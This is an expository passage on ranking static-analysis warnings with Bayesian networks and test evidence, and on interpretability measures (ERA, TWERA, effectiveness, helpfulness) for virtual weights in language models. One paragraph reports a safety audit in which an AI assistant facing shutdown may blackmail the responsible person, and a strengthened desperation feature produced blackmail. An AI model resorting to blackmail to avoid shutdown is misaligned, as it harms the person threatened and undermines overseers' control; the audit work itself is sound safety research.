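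Their example is a file server in which several threads may try to close the same connection. The closing routine first tests a flag. If the flag is set, the thread leaves; otherwise, it sets the flag and cleans up. A lock lets only one thread at a time do this test, so only one thread ever reaches the cleanup code. The analyzer ignores branch conditions, so it includes a path on which a second thread also passes the test. This infeasible path leads to four false warnings about *data races*, in which two threads access the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it.

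Bingo records how the analyzer derived each warning. A typical rule in the analyzer is that if two instructions can run at the same time, the first can also run at the same time as whatever follows the second, unless a lock prevents it. Such a rule can lead from true statements to a false one, so Bingo assigns it a probability of being right. The derivations form a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which the probability of each statement depends on the statements from which it follows. The user inspects the most probable warning and labels it true or false, and Bingo recalculates the probabilities of the rest.

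Suppose the eax/ebx program also writes ebx to a log file just after sending it. In a first step, the analyzer derives statement F, that the secret can be in ebx at line 7. In a second step, it derives two warnings from F: S, that the program sends the secret, and L, that the program logs it. If each step is right with probability 0.9, then P(F) = 0.9, and S and L each have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The user inspects S and finds that it is false. By Bayes' rule,

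P(F | not S) = P(not S | F) × P(F) / P(not S) = 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47,

P(L | not S) = 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.43.

Rejecting S nearly halves the probability of L, which is correct here because both warnings depend on path A. In the file server, rejecting one false warning lowered the probability of a related one from 0.324 to 0.030. An unrelated warning about a real data race stayed at 0.279 and moved to the top of the list.

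These probabilities measure confidence that a statement is true, while data-flow frequencies measure how often something happens. A leak that occurs once in a million runs has a frequency close to 0, but an ideal ranking would give it a probability close to 1.

Raghothaman and colleagues tested Bingo on eight Java programs and eight Android apps. To find all the true warnings, a user had to inspect 58.5% fewer warnings than in random order, and 44.2% fewer than with a ranking based on an earlier classifier. In a study with 21 Java programmers, small numbers of wrong labels didn't affect the ranking much.

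### Adding evidence from test runs

The same kind of update can also wrongly lower the probability of a real bug. Chen, Heo and Raghothaman (2021), in *Boosting Static Analysis Accuracy with Instrumented Test Executions*, give an example from the Linux program sort. Of the analyzer's 715 warnings about it, one is a real bug, in which the program may move data outside an array. Two false warnings about the lines just before it have almost the same derivation, and all three start with a probability of 0.873. When the user rejects the first false warning, the probability of the real bug falls to 0.137.

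The tool DynaBoost adds evidence from test runs to Bingo's network. For each flow of data that the analyzer predicts in a C program, DynaBoost tries to insert source code that labels the data at the start of the flow and looks for the label at the end. It then compiles the program and runs its test suite. Someone who has only a stripped binary can't use this procedure because it needs the source. Even with the source, DynaBoost could add its code at only 58% of the intended places.

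No test of sort runs the code with the bug, but the tests confirm an earlier part of the flow that all three warnings share. With this evidence, the real bug's probability starts at 0.970 and falls only to 0.650 when the user rejects the first false warning. The two-step derivation shows why. If a test confirmed F, its probability would be 1, and S and L would each have a probability of 0.9. Rejecting S would then leave L at 0.9, because only an error in the step from F to S could explain the false warning.

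If no test produces a flow, DynaBoost adds no evidence about it. In the eax/ebx program, F would keep its probability of 0.9 however many tests ran without producing it. Its warnings could still fall in the ranking as warnings with confirmed flows moved past them. This caution makes sense when the tests may be poor, but it also means that even thousands of varied tests that never produce a flow don't count against it. DynaBoost gives more weight to flows that occur in a larger share of the tests, although one occurrence is enough to prove that a flow is possible.

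Test evidence can lower a bug's rank enough to hide it. In the program readelf, no test runs the function that contains the bug. With DynaBoost's network but no test evidence, a user would find the bug after 36 inspections. Adding the test evidence raised the number to 88 because it favoured warnings in other functions. The number fell to 49 when Chen and colleagues manually confirmed one step in the derivation of the bug.

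Even when a test confirms that data flows from one place to another, there may be no bug, because the program may check the data along the way. When Chen and colleagues added the test evidence to Bingo's original network, the average number of inspections rose from 92 to 156. DynaBoost therefore distinguishes between a flow and an unchecked flow, and the tests provide evidence only that a flow exists.

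Chen and colleagues evaluated DynaBoost on 13 C programs with known bugs. To find all of these bugs, a user had to inspect an average of 60 warnings, 35% fewer than with Bingo. DynaBoost did better than Bingo on nine programs and worse on four. They also report an 89% reduction compared with having no ranking, but they measure this against all 565 warnings in an average program. Someone who read the warnings in random order would on average find a single bug about halfway through. The tests used a simulated user that labelled the known bugs as real and every other warning as false.

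### Choosing which warning to inspect next

Bingo and DynaBoost always show the user the most probable warning. In *BeeR*, Lin, Yan and Zhang (2026) argue that this can waste effort, because the most probable warning isn't always the most informative. Their tool keeps Bingo's network and its updates but sometimes shows a different warning.

In one example, Bingo ranks seven warnings, e1 to e7, that an analyzer issues about objects that several threads may access. Only e2, e3 and e4 are real. The user first rejects e1, which lowers the probabilities of e2 and e3. The user then confirms e4, which raises the probabilities of e5, e6 and e7 to 0.986 because their derivations are similar to that of e4. The user rejects e5 and e6, but Bingo still gives e7 a probability of 0.950, compared with 0.673 for e2 and e3, so it shows e7 next. If there were 50 more warnings like e7, the user would have to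 reject them all before getting to e2.

BeeR groups warnings that share nearby steps in their derivations. After a set number of rejections in a row, two in this example, it picks a warning from a different group. It gives priority to groups with no confirmed warnings, then to those with the fewest rejections, and then to those with the most uninspected warnings. Within the group, it picks the least probable warning, because Bingo's usual selection would be unlikely to reach it soon. Here BeeR picks e3. The user confirms it, which raises the probability of e2 to 0.964 and moves e2 to the top of the ranking.

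Lin and colleagues tested BeeR on two analyses of Java programs and one of C programs. With BeeR, users had to inspect an average of 21% fewer false warnings than with Bingo's usual choice before finding all the real ones, and 32% fewer before finding 90% of them. The benefit was often larger for programs that needed many inspections. In the Java program xalan, users had to inspect 233 false warnings instead of 401 before finding all 75 real races. In the image tool optipng, which had only one real warning, they had to inspect 17 instead of 13.

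BeeR learns only from the user's labels and doesn't run the program. The papers that introduced these three ranking tools don't test them on stripped native binaries. Chen and colleagues say their approach mainly requires an analyzer whose derivations can be reconstructed and whose intermediate conclusions can be observed in test runs. A binary analyzer could in principle meet both conditions, but its derivations would also have to include its guesses about which memory locations belong to the same variable.

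## How does coactivation weighting filter virtual weights?

DynaBoost needs source code, a compiler and a test suite to check whether a predicted flow of data ever happens. Similar evidence is easier to collect for a neural network. A researcher runs the model on a large sample of text, records the features' activations and counts how often the two features that a virtual weight connects are active on the same token. Two measures, ERA and TWERA, multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of this kind, so even a large weight drops to zero if its two features are never active together.

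### Averaging over many tokens

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) splits the direct influence of one feature on another into the source's activation, which varies with the text, and the virtual weight, which is fixed. In the paper's motivating example, an experiment on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. It doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another prompt, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active without the later one. Virtual weights cover every possible source, but they include all the interference, so a researcher wants the activations as well.

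An average over many tokens combines the two factors. Write V for the virtual weight from a source s to a target t, and a_s and a_t for their activations. On any one token, s adds V × a_s to the input of t. If t is inactive, the addition produces no activation, so it counts as zero. The average of what remains is the *expected residual attribution*:

ERA(s, t) = E[1(a_t > 0) × V × a_s] = V × E[1(a_t > 0) × a_s].

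E is the average over all tokens in the sample, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. V can be moved outside the average because it is the same on every token. Ameisen and colleagues credit this calculation to Dunefsky and colleagues and compare it to averaging many attribution graphs while keeping only the direct influences within a token.

ERA counts a token in full even if the target is barely active there, and weak activations often have little to do with what a feature usually represents. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced the *target-weighted* version, which replaces the 0 or 1 with the target's activation and divides by that activation's average:

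TWERA(s, t) = V × E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t].

TWERA is the average of the source's contributions, V × a_s, weighted by the target's activation on each token. It measures how much s contributes to t when t is active, whereas ERA measures the contribution per token of text.

### Ten tokens

In the earlier example with one source and three targets, the virtual weights were 0.6 to t1, 0.9 to t2 and 0.2 to t3. Suppose the features now have these activations on a text of ten tokens:

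| Feature | Tokens 1–3 | Token 4 | Tokens 5–6 | Tokens 7–8 | Tokens 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| t3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While t1 is active, the activations of s add up to 6, so their average over ten tokens is 0.6. The average activation of t1 is 0.3. The other two targets work the same way:

| Target | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
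|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2 |
| t2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0 / 0.2 = 0 |
| t3 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 1.6 |

The raw weights rank t2 first, then t1, then t3. ERA and TWERA both rank t2 last, but ERA ranks t1 first and TWERA ranks t3 first. They differ because t3 is active on only one of the ten tokens. ERA averages t3's contribution over all ten tokens, whereas TWERA ignores the tokens on which t3 is inactive. If a target always has the same strength when active, its TWERA is its ERA divided by the fraction of tokens on which it is active.

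This division matters when ranking the outputs of one source, because some targets are much rarer than others. It doesn't change a ranking of the inputs to one target, because every score is divided by the same number. Only the treatment of weak activations can change that order. If t1 were also active at strength 0.1 on token 4, where s is active at strength 8, ERA for t1 would more than double, from 0.36 to 0.84, but TWERA would rise only from 1.2 to about 1.32.

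TWERA can be unstable for rare targets. If the data had one more token on which t3 was active at strength 1 and s was inactive, t3's TWERA would halve to 0.8 and t1 would rank first.

Neither measure gives the change in the target's activation. On token 4, s adds 1.6 to the input of t3, but t3's activation is only 1, so other features must have subtracted 0.6. s also adds 4.8 to t1 and 7.2 to t2 on this token, and something must have cancelled both, but neither score for s shows what.

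### A comparison with data-flow frequency

ERA resembles data-flow frequency analysis, although none of the papers on ERA makes this comparison. Both methods start with a graph derived from code or weights and use recorded frequencies to estimate how much each connection matters.

Multiplying the separate branch frequencies of the eax/ebx program gave an estimate of 21 leaks when there were none. Multiplying separate statistics for s and t2 causes the same kind of error. The average activation of s is 1.4, t2 is active on a fifth of the tokens, and the virtual weight is 0.9, so the product is 0.9 × 1.4 × 0.2, or about 0.25. The result for t1 is also 0.25, so t2 would tie for first place. ERA avoids this error by using the activations of both features on the same token, much as a path profile records both branch outcomes in the same run.

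However, ERA covers only two features at a time, while a path profile can cover a whole sequence of branches. Suppose a feature for the word "bank" is active together with a river feature in some texts and with a loan feature in others. If the virtual weights are positive, a graph of ERA values will connect "river" to "bank" and "bank" to "loan". Both connections are real, but together they form a spurious route from "river" to "loan" if those two features are never active on the same token. A similar error occurs in BDA when it joins the load on path B to the send on path C.

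### What reweighting does to a real feature

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections of the game-name feature in their 18-layer model by TWERA instead of raw weight, many more of the top connections made sense. The two most interpretable features in the original list, another feature that promotes names of games and one for Ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top, and many of the unrelated features disappeared.

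This is consistent with the weights containing useful connections hidden among interference. But the evidence covers a single feature, and people judged by eye whether its connections made sense. Features that are active on the same tokens also tend to concern the same subject, so a list sorted by coactivation alone might look sensible even if the weights were random. A stricter test would shuffle the virtual weights before multiplying them by the coactivation statistics and check whether the list got worse.

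### Restricting the features to one subject

A simpler filter reduces the number of features without changing the weights. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. In the 18-layer model, the 2,931 features prominent on these problems form at most 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for a CLT with 10 million features.

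Most of the remaining connections were interpretable from the raw virtual weights. For example, one group of features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and another group responds to endings of 7 and 8. Both groups excite features that promote answers ending in 5. An attribution graph for 36 + 59 had already shown parts of this circuit, and the virtual weights gave a version that also covers other sums.

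Addition is an unusually favourable case because the researchers could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 problems, which fully describes the feature within this domain. They had no such plots for most other subjects. Even for addition, they had mislabelled several features when they relied on ordinary text examples.

The restriction doesn't require two features to be active together, so a feature for sums that end in 5 and another for sums that end in 3 can both pass the filter. Some interference may therefore remain, but the filter also keeps the negative weights that stop the wrong answer from becoming active, which ERA and TWERA would remove. However, it drops any feature that responds to only a few of the sums, and it doesn't show what the remaining features do outside arithmetic.

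Ameisen and colleagues also had some success beyond arithmetic. For instance, the features strongly connected to a general "harmful requests" feature represented specific kinds of harm. But for the most part, they still found global connections difficult to understand.

### Predicting which feature changes an answer

If TWERA finds the connections a feature actually uses, it should help predict the effect of changing that feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a small test of this. The researchers asked a model what colour grass is and found two features that respond to "green", mostly in computer code, and promote words for green. When they inhibited one by multiplying its activation by a negative number, the model's answer changed from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting the other made no difference.

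The two features' connections to later layers helped to explain this. The feature that made no difference connected most strongly, as ranked by TWERA, to features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as one that predicts the next digits of a code. The other feature connected to features for colour names in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". When the researchers then asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the colour-code feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

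They collected 10 groups of three to five features that looked similar in this way. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a certain prompt when inhibited. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and varied the information they gave it about the features. The score is (the correct feature's rank − 1) / (the number of features − 1), so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

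| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Texts and the tokens it promotes most | 0.446 |
| Texts and later features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the texts alone, Opus did little better than guessing. The later features lowered the score by 0.076, while the promoted tokens lowered it by only 0.011. In a group of four, moving the correct feature up one place lowers the score by 0.33, so the average gain from the later features is about a quarter of a place. With only 10 groups, a few lucky rankings could account for much of that gain. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

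The test also didn't compare TWERA with raw virtual weights, so its result may not depend on the coactivation statistics. It still suggests that a feature's connections contain information that its activating texts don't.

The same update applies the method to a safety audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku usually recognizes the test and refuses to blackmail the person. Of several features related to desperation that the researchers examined, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than merely discussing it. It was also the only one that led the model to resort to blackmail when strengthened. Such hints could save many experiments in an audit with many similar candidates, even if they are often wrong.

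### Small weights that rise to the top

A filter for interference should mostly lower the rank of large weights that do nothing, but TWERA also raises small ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. TWERA therefore changes the ranking far more than a filter would, and only a weight of exactly zero is certain to stay at zero.

This is unsurprising given the formula. If s and t are statistically independent, E[a_s × a_t] equals E[a_s] × E[a_t], and TWERA reduces to V × E[a_s]. Suppose s is active at strength 1 on one token in 114,000, the average rate for features in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model. An unrelated target then gets a score of V/114,000, while a target that is active only when s is gets the full V. Coactivation can therefore outweigh a difference of several orders of magnitude between virtual weights.

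Sometimes this is correct. In the ten-token example, t3 has the smallest weight, but s is so active on token 4 that it makes a large contribution there. The ranking is more misleading when two features are active together only because they respond to the same words. Suppose a target always has the same strength when active, and consider two possible sources:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation | Share of the target's active tokens | TWERA |
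|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 5 | 100% | 0.05 |
| q | 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 0.02 |

Because TWERA is an average, it can rank a constant, negligible contribution above an occasional, decisive one. Here it ranks p above q, although p only ever adds 0.05 to the target's input, which will rarely determine whether the target becomes active, while q adds 1 whenever it is active.

Even so, ERA and TWERA may be adequate for finding candidates to examine. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats both as approximations to effectiveness, assuming that large effects inside the network also reach its output. In that model, a modified ERA gave results quite similar to the paper's direct estimate of effectiveness.

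### Connections through attention

ERA and TWERA cover only the direct route within a single token, so they leave out much of what a transformer does. In an acronym example from *Circuit Tracing*, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Several features for "Digital" become active on that word. Through attention heads, they excite features at the end of the prompt that promote a "D" in the right position. The two sets of features may never be active on the same token, so their ERA could be zero even though the model depends on the connection.

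Virtual weights can include an attention head. The weight is then the product of the vector that the source writes, the head's matrix, and the vector that the target reads. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model, with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model has to continue with a year later than 1737. They used all 100 possible values for the last two digits of the starting year and selected the features of one late MLP layer whose activations varied most. Then they followed the strongest fixed connections from these features back through one attention head to features in the first layer.

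Two-digit numbers were among the tokens that most strongly excited those early features, even though they make up only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens. The connections were readable without coactivation statistics, but the researchers had already narrowed the search to one task and one head.

Doing this for a whole model is much harder. Every head adds another set of virtual weights, and their importance varies with the text because it depends on how strongly the head attends from one token to another. Signals can also pass through several heads in succession. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a list of weights for individual heads would miss those combinations, and that researchers would still need to understand why each head attends where it does.

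### Negative weights that prevent coactivation

The most serious fault is that ERA gives a score of zero to a negative weight that suppresses its target completely, even though it counts one that only weakens its target. Suppose a target t has a threshold of 0.5 and gets an input of 4 from other features whenever s is active at strength 2. If the virtual weight from s to t is −1, s subtracts 2, so t is active at strength 2 and ERA counts a contribution of −2 on each of these tokens. If the weight is −3, s subtracts 6 and t is inactive. The two features are then never active together, so ERA has no contribution to count.

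Ameisen and colleagues found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. When the model recognizes Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features must be inactive for it to answer, so they don't appear in the attribution graph. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and looking for features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also warn that any filter on global weights based on co-occurrence will miss important inhibitory connections.

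A security check in a program has the same effect, though none of these papers makes the comparison. Suppose a program copies a message into a 64-byte buffer only if the message is no longer than 64 bytes. However many runs an analyst records, an overlong message and the copy will never occur together. The check prevents this, so an analyst who removed it as irrelevant to the copy would let the next overlong message overwrite other memory. The program's control-flow graph does show that the copy depends on the check. In a network, a coactivation filter removes the inhibitory weight, which is the connection that would show the dependence.

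One remedy is to compare the target's activation with what it would be if the weight were zero. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses this *counterfactual* calculation for weights that lead to features. For the weight of −3, t is inactive but would be active at strength 4 without the weight, so the weight's effect is −4. For the weight of −1, the effect is −2. In the original two-dimensional example, t2's total input was 0.46, with s contributing 0.9. t2 would be below its threshold with or without s, so the effect is zero. The calculation can separate a negative weight that suppresses its target from a weight that makes no difference, even though the source and target are never active together in either case.

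The paper gives an example in which the direct connections mainly inhibit a feature. This feature, in the tiny model, is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in repeated blocks of declarations in code. Other whitespace tokens in code give it about as much input through attention as line breaks do, but they also have strong negative weights to it, so it is inactive or only weakly active on them. Its largest positive weights come from token positions and are misleading, because a nearly equal and opposite input through attention cancels most of the variation they produce. The negative weights from whitespace, together with the weight from the line break, were among the most effective.

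Counterfactual effects take far more computation than coactivation statistics. With 88 active features on a token, there are fewer than 4,000 coactive pairs. Finding suppressed targets requires checking each active feature against every feature in later layers, which could be hundreds of millions of pairs per token in a CLT with 10 million features. The calculation also removes only one weight at a time. If two features each suppress the same target completely, removing either weight alone leaves the target inactive, so both weights get a score of zero.

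## Does a discarded weight really do nothing?

ERA and TWERA use coactivation to estimate how much a weight matters. A more direct test is to set the weight to zero, run the network on a lot of text and see whether its predictions get worse. Nobody can do this for every weight in a large model, but in a small network researchers can remove enough weights to check what the filters keep and discard.

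### Four rankings in a toy network

Olah and colleagues ran such a check in a toy network. They counted a virtual weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. Then they ranked the weights by raw size, ERA, TWERA and how often both ends are active together, and compared each ranking with the real weights.

The usual scores for such a comparison are *precision*, the share of the selected weights that are real, and *recall*, the share of the real weights that are selected. Recall treats all real weights as equally important. Suppose a network has four real weights, and removing them raises the loss by 0.05, 0.01, 0.0002 and 0.0002. One ranking selects the first two, another selects the last two, and each also selects one interference weight. Both have a precision of two thirds and a recall of one half. But the real weights selected by the first ranking account for more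 than 99% of the total effect on the loss, and those selected by the second account for less than 1%.

Olah and colleagues therefore prefer *loss gain* to recall. Loss gain is the sum of the selected weights' effects on the loss. They found the results much more promising by this measure, which suggests that the real weights the rankings missed were mostly unimportant.

Loss gain adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but a filter removes thousands at once. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, object that this sum ignores interactions between the removed weights. They rebuilt the toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, but fixed the compressing matrix instead of training it. For each ranking, they kept the top k weights, set the rest to zero and measured the resulting loss.

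They also tested rankings that use the loss directly. Their own method gives every weight a score. At each training step, it picks a random k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring weights, shrinks the others towards zero and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. This method and an existing one based on gradients identified the real weights far better than the four heuristics did. With the best version, removing some weights made the loss lower than the intact network's, as one would expect if those weights were harmful.

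This comparison favours the new methods, since they use the loss and the heuristics don't. The learned ranking also has to store a score for every virtual weight and update it thousands of times. That is easy for 16,384 weights but not for the hundreds of trillions in a large CLT.

### A language model written out as 331 million weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the removal test to its one-layer transformer, trained on English text and code. The model has four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. It has no normalisation, a step in most transformers that rescales the residual stream, so each route through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

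Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They added the transcoder's error back as a separate correction, so the expanded model makes exactly the same predictions as the original. The input at each place in the text is one of 4,096 tokens and one of 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 input units. Together with the features and the logits, these form six families of virtual weights:

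| From | To | Route | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| inputs | logits | direct | 21.0 |
| inputs | features | direct | 21.0 |
| features | logits | direct | 16.8 |
| inputs | logits | through an attention head | 83.9 |
| inputs | features | through an attention head | 83.9 |
| inputs | inputs | sets how strongly a head attends from one to the other | 104.9 |

The last three families are larger because each of the four heads has its own set. The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

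### Effectiveness: how far a weight moves the predictions

Effectiveness measures how different the output probabilities would be without the weight. Write p for the model's probabilities on some token of text and a for the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits there. Removing the weight subtracts a from the logits and gives new probabilities p′. A standard measure of the difference is the *KL divergence*, the sum over all possible next tokens j of p_j × log(p_j / p′_j). Since probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, this equals

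KL = mean(a) + log(mean(e^(−a))),

where both means are averages over the possible next tokens, weighted by p. If a is small, the second term is approximately −mean(a) + ½ Var(a). The means cancel, and only half the variance remains. Effectiveness is the average of this quantity over the text:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

A variance makes sense here because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and such a shift has zero variance.

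A virtual weight w that leads to a single logit j adds s × w to that logit, where s is the activation of the source, and nothing to the others. The formula then becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)].

The effect therefore depends on how plausible the target token is when the source is active. If s is always 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.000045. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 2,000 times as much.

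If the weight leads to a feature, its effectiveness depends on the counterfactual change in the feature's activation, Δf, and on how that change affects the output. Δf also covers suppressed targets. If v is the list of the feature's weights to the logits, the effectiveness is ½ E[Δf² Var_p(v)]. ERA includes only information about the feature's activation, so it can give a high score to a weight that strongly excites a feature with almost no influence on the output.

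Removing a weight that controls attention shifts some of a head's attention from one position to others. This matters only if the head would carry different information from those positions.

Turner and colleagues computed the effectiveness of all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. For weights to the logits, w² doesn't depend on the text, so one can collect the averages in a single pass and multiply them by w² at the end.

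### Helpfulness: whether the change is an improvement

An effective weight can make the predictions better or worse. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, and the loss on one token of text is −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a weight to logit j, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if j comes next,

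and by the first term alone if another token comes next.

With s again equal to 1, removing a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 raises the loss by 0.79 if that token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 if another does. The weight therefore helps on average only if the token comes next in more than 21% of such cases.

Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. Weights that lead to features or control attention have no formula as simple as this one, and the calculation is computationally demanding. Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness on a billion tokens, but only for samples of the weights.

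### Three examples from the model

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is the misleading one to "utions", but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Other paths make "utions" so unlikely that this weight barely changes the probabilities. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" was no longer near the top, and "T" and "E" took the first two places. "E" is the correct continuation in ACETYLCHOLINE, and "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does.

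The model correctly predicts "E" even though none of its three main paths ranks it first. The top-ranked token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. But all three paths give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total when the model adds the scores together.

Another feature in the model responds to Chinese text, and its raw weights are already easy to interpret. The largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters. The most negative lead to pieces of text in the Latin alphabet, such as " European". These large weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. A large virtual weight is therefore not in itself a sign of interference.

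A third feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest raw weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some interference stays near the top among the helpful weights, because the feature's most harmful weights are also quite effective. No cutoff on effectiveness can separate harmful weights from helpful ones, because effectiveness doesn't measure whether a change improves the predictions.

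The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" varies by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap that would give a natural cutoff between useful and useless weights. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness to see whether the examples are typical. The least effective weights had helpfulness close to zero, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This is expected, because training puts little pressure on weights that barely affect the loss.

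### Removing most of the weights at once

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used for training or scoring.

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Loss is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for a model that gives all 4,096 tokens the same probability. A rise of 0.011 nats means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability falls by about 1%, and a rise of 0.070 means that it falls by about 7%.

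Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage than removing the least effective ones first. Effectiveness was the better guide in every family except negative weights from features to logits.

Only about 5% of the 331 million weights have an effectiveness of zero, so most of the 70% that were removed have some influence on the predictions, although their combined influence is worth only about 0.01 nats. Even after 85% of the weights are removed, the graph still has about 50 million, far more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, which is close to the original parameter count, the predictions became much worse.

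### How many weights are helpful

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled weights to test whether a filter based on helpfulness could remove more. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of them, and about 13% had no effect at all. The sign was uncertain for many others, but weights that were helpful beyond statistical doubt still made up tens of percent of the sample. If that holds for the whole model, tens of millions of weights are helpful, and a filter that kept them all would leave a graph far too large to read.

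However, most of these weights help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. The smaller set contains about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. That might be acceptable if each weight were easy to understand, but choosing the right 8 million would require first measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million.

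In the sample, the helpful effects on the loss add up to 0.000144 nats and the harmful ones to 0.0000112, about a thirteenth as much. If the sample is representative, the totals for the full model are roughly 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. Losing 10% of the help would then raise the loss by about 0.6 nats, which is a lot for a model that is only 4.9 nats better than uniform guessing. Losing 1% would raise it by about 0.06 nats, close to the measured increase from keeping only the most effective 15%.

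This supports the view of Turner and colleagues that a sharper filter would not make the graph much smaller. But a filter based on helpfulness might give better predictions for the same number of weights, because it would also remove harmful weights that a filter based on effectiveness keeps. These totals are rough, since they assume that the effect of removing several weights is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

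### Why small effects may not stay small

Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, study a related problem in *pruning*, the removal of parameters to make a network cheaper to run. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, the rise in loss from removing a set of weights is approximately

½ × (sum over all removed i and j of w_i × H_ij × w_j).

H_ij describes how the effect of changing weight i depends on weight j. The terms with i = j are the increases in loss from removing each weight alone, and the others are interactions. Suppose removing either of two weights alone raises the loss by 0.01. Removing both can raise it by anything from 0, if their effects cancel, to 0.04, if they push the output in exactly the same direction.

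The range gets wider with more weights. Suppose 1,000 sources are active on the same tokens and each adds the same small amount to the same logit. If each weight has an effectiveness of 10⁻⁹, the individual scores add up to 10⁻⁶. But removing all the weights shifts the logit 1,000 times as far as removing one, and the effect grows with the square of the shift, so their joint effectiveness is 10⁻³. If half of the weights instead pushed the logit up and half pushed it down by the same amount, removing all of them would have no effect.

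Yu and colleagues use this in their method, which starts with a set of weights to remove and repeatedly swaps weights in and out of it to find a set whose effects cancel. The method outperformed other ways of choosing weights when they removed a large share of the network.

The rises in loss in the table above include such interactions, because Turner and colleagues removed all of the weights together. The helpfulness figures come from removing one weight at a time, so they don't include these interactions.

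Within this approximation, removing a single ordinary parameter at a minimum of the loss can't lower the loss, because training would already have moved the parameter towards zero. Harmful virtual weights can still exist at that minimum, because they aren't parameters and training can't adjust them separately.

### A better basis or a better filter

Turner and colleagues conclude that finding a better *basis*, the set of units used to describe the model, would help more than improving the filter. Suppose a model has learned that tokens that end a word usually come before tokens that begin a new one. With 500 tokens of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, this rule takes 500,000 weights between tokens. All of them may be helpful, so no filter could safely remove them. A description with one unit for "end of word" and another for "start of word" would need one connection between the two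 units and 1,500 to link them to their tokens.

Nobody has yet found a basis that makes this model sparse, so the conclusion is still only a reasonable conjecture. Turner and colleagues suggest using effectiveness and helpfulness to recognise such a basis. In a good basis, most weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few that remained would be enough to explain the predictions.

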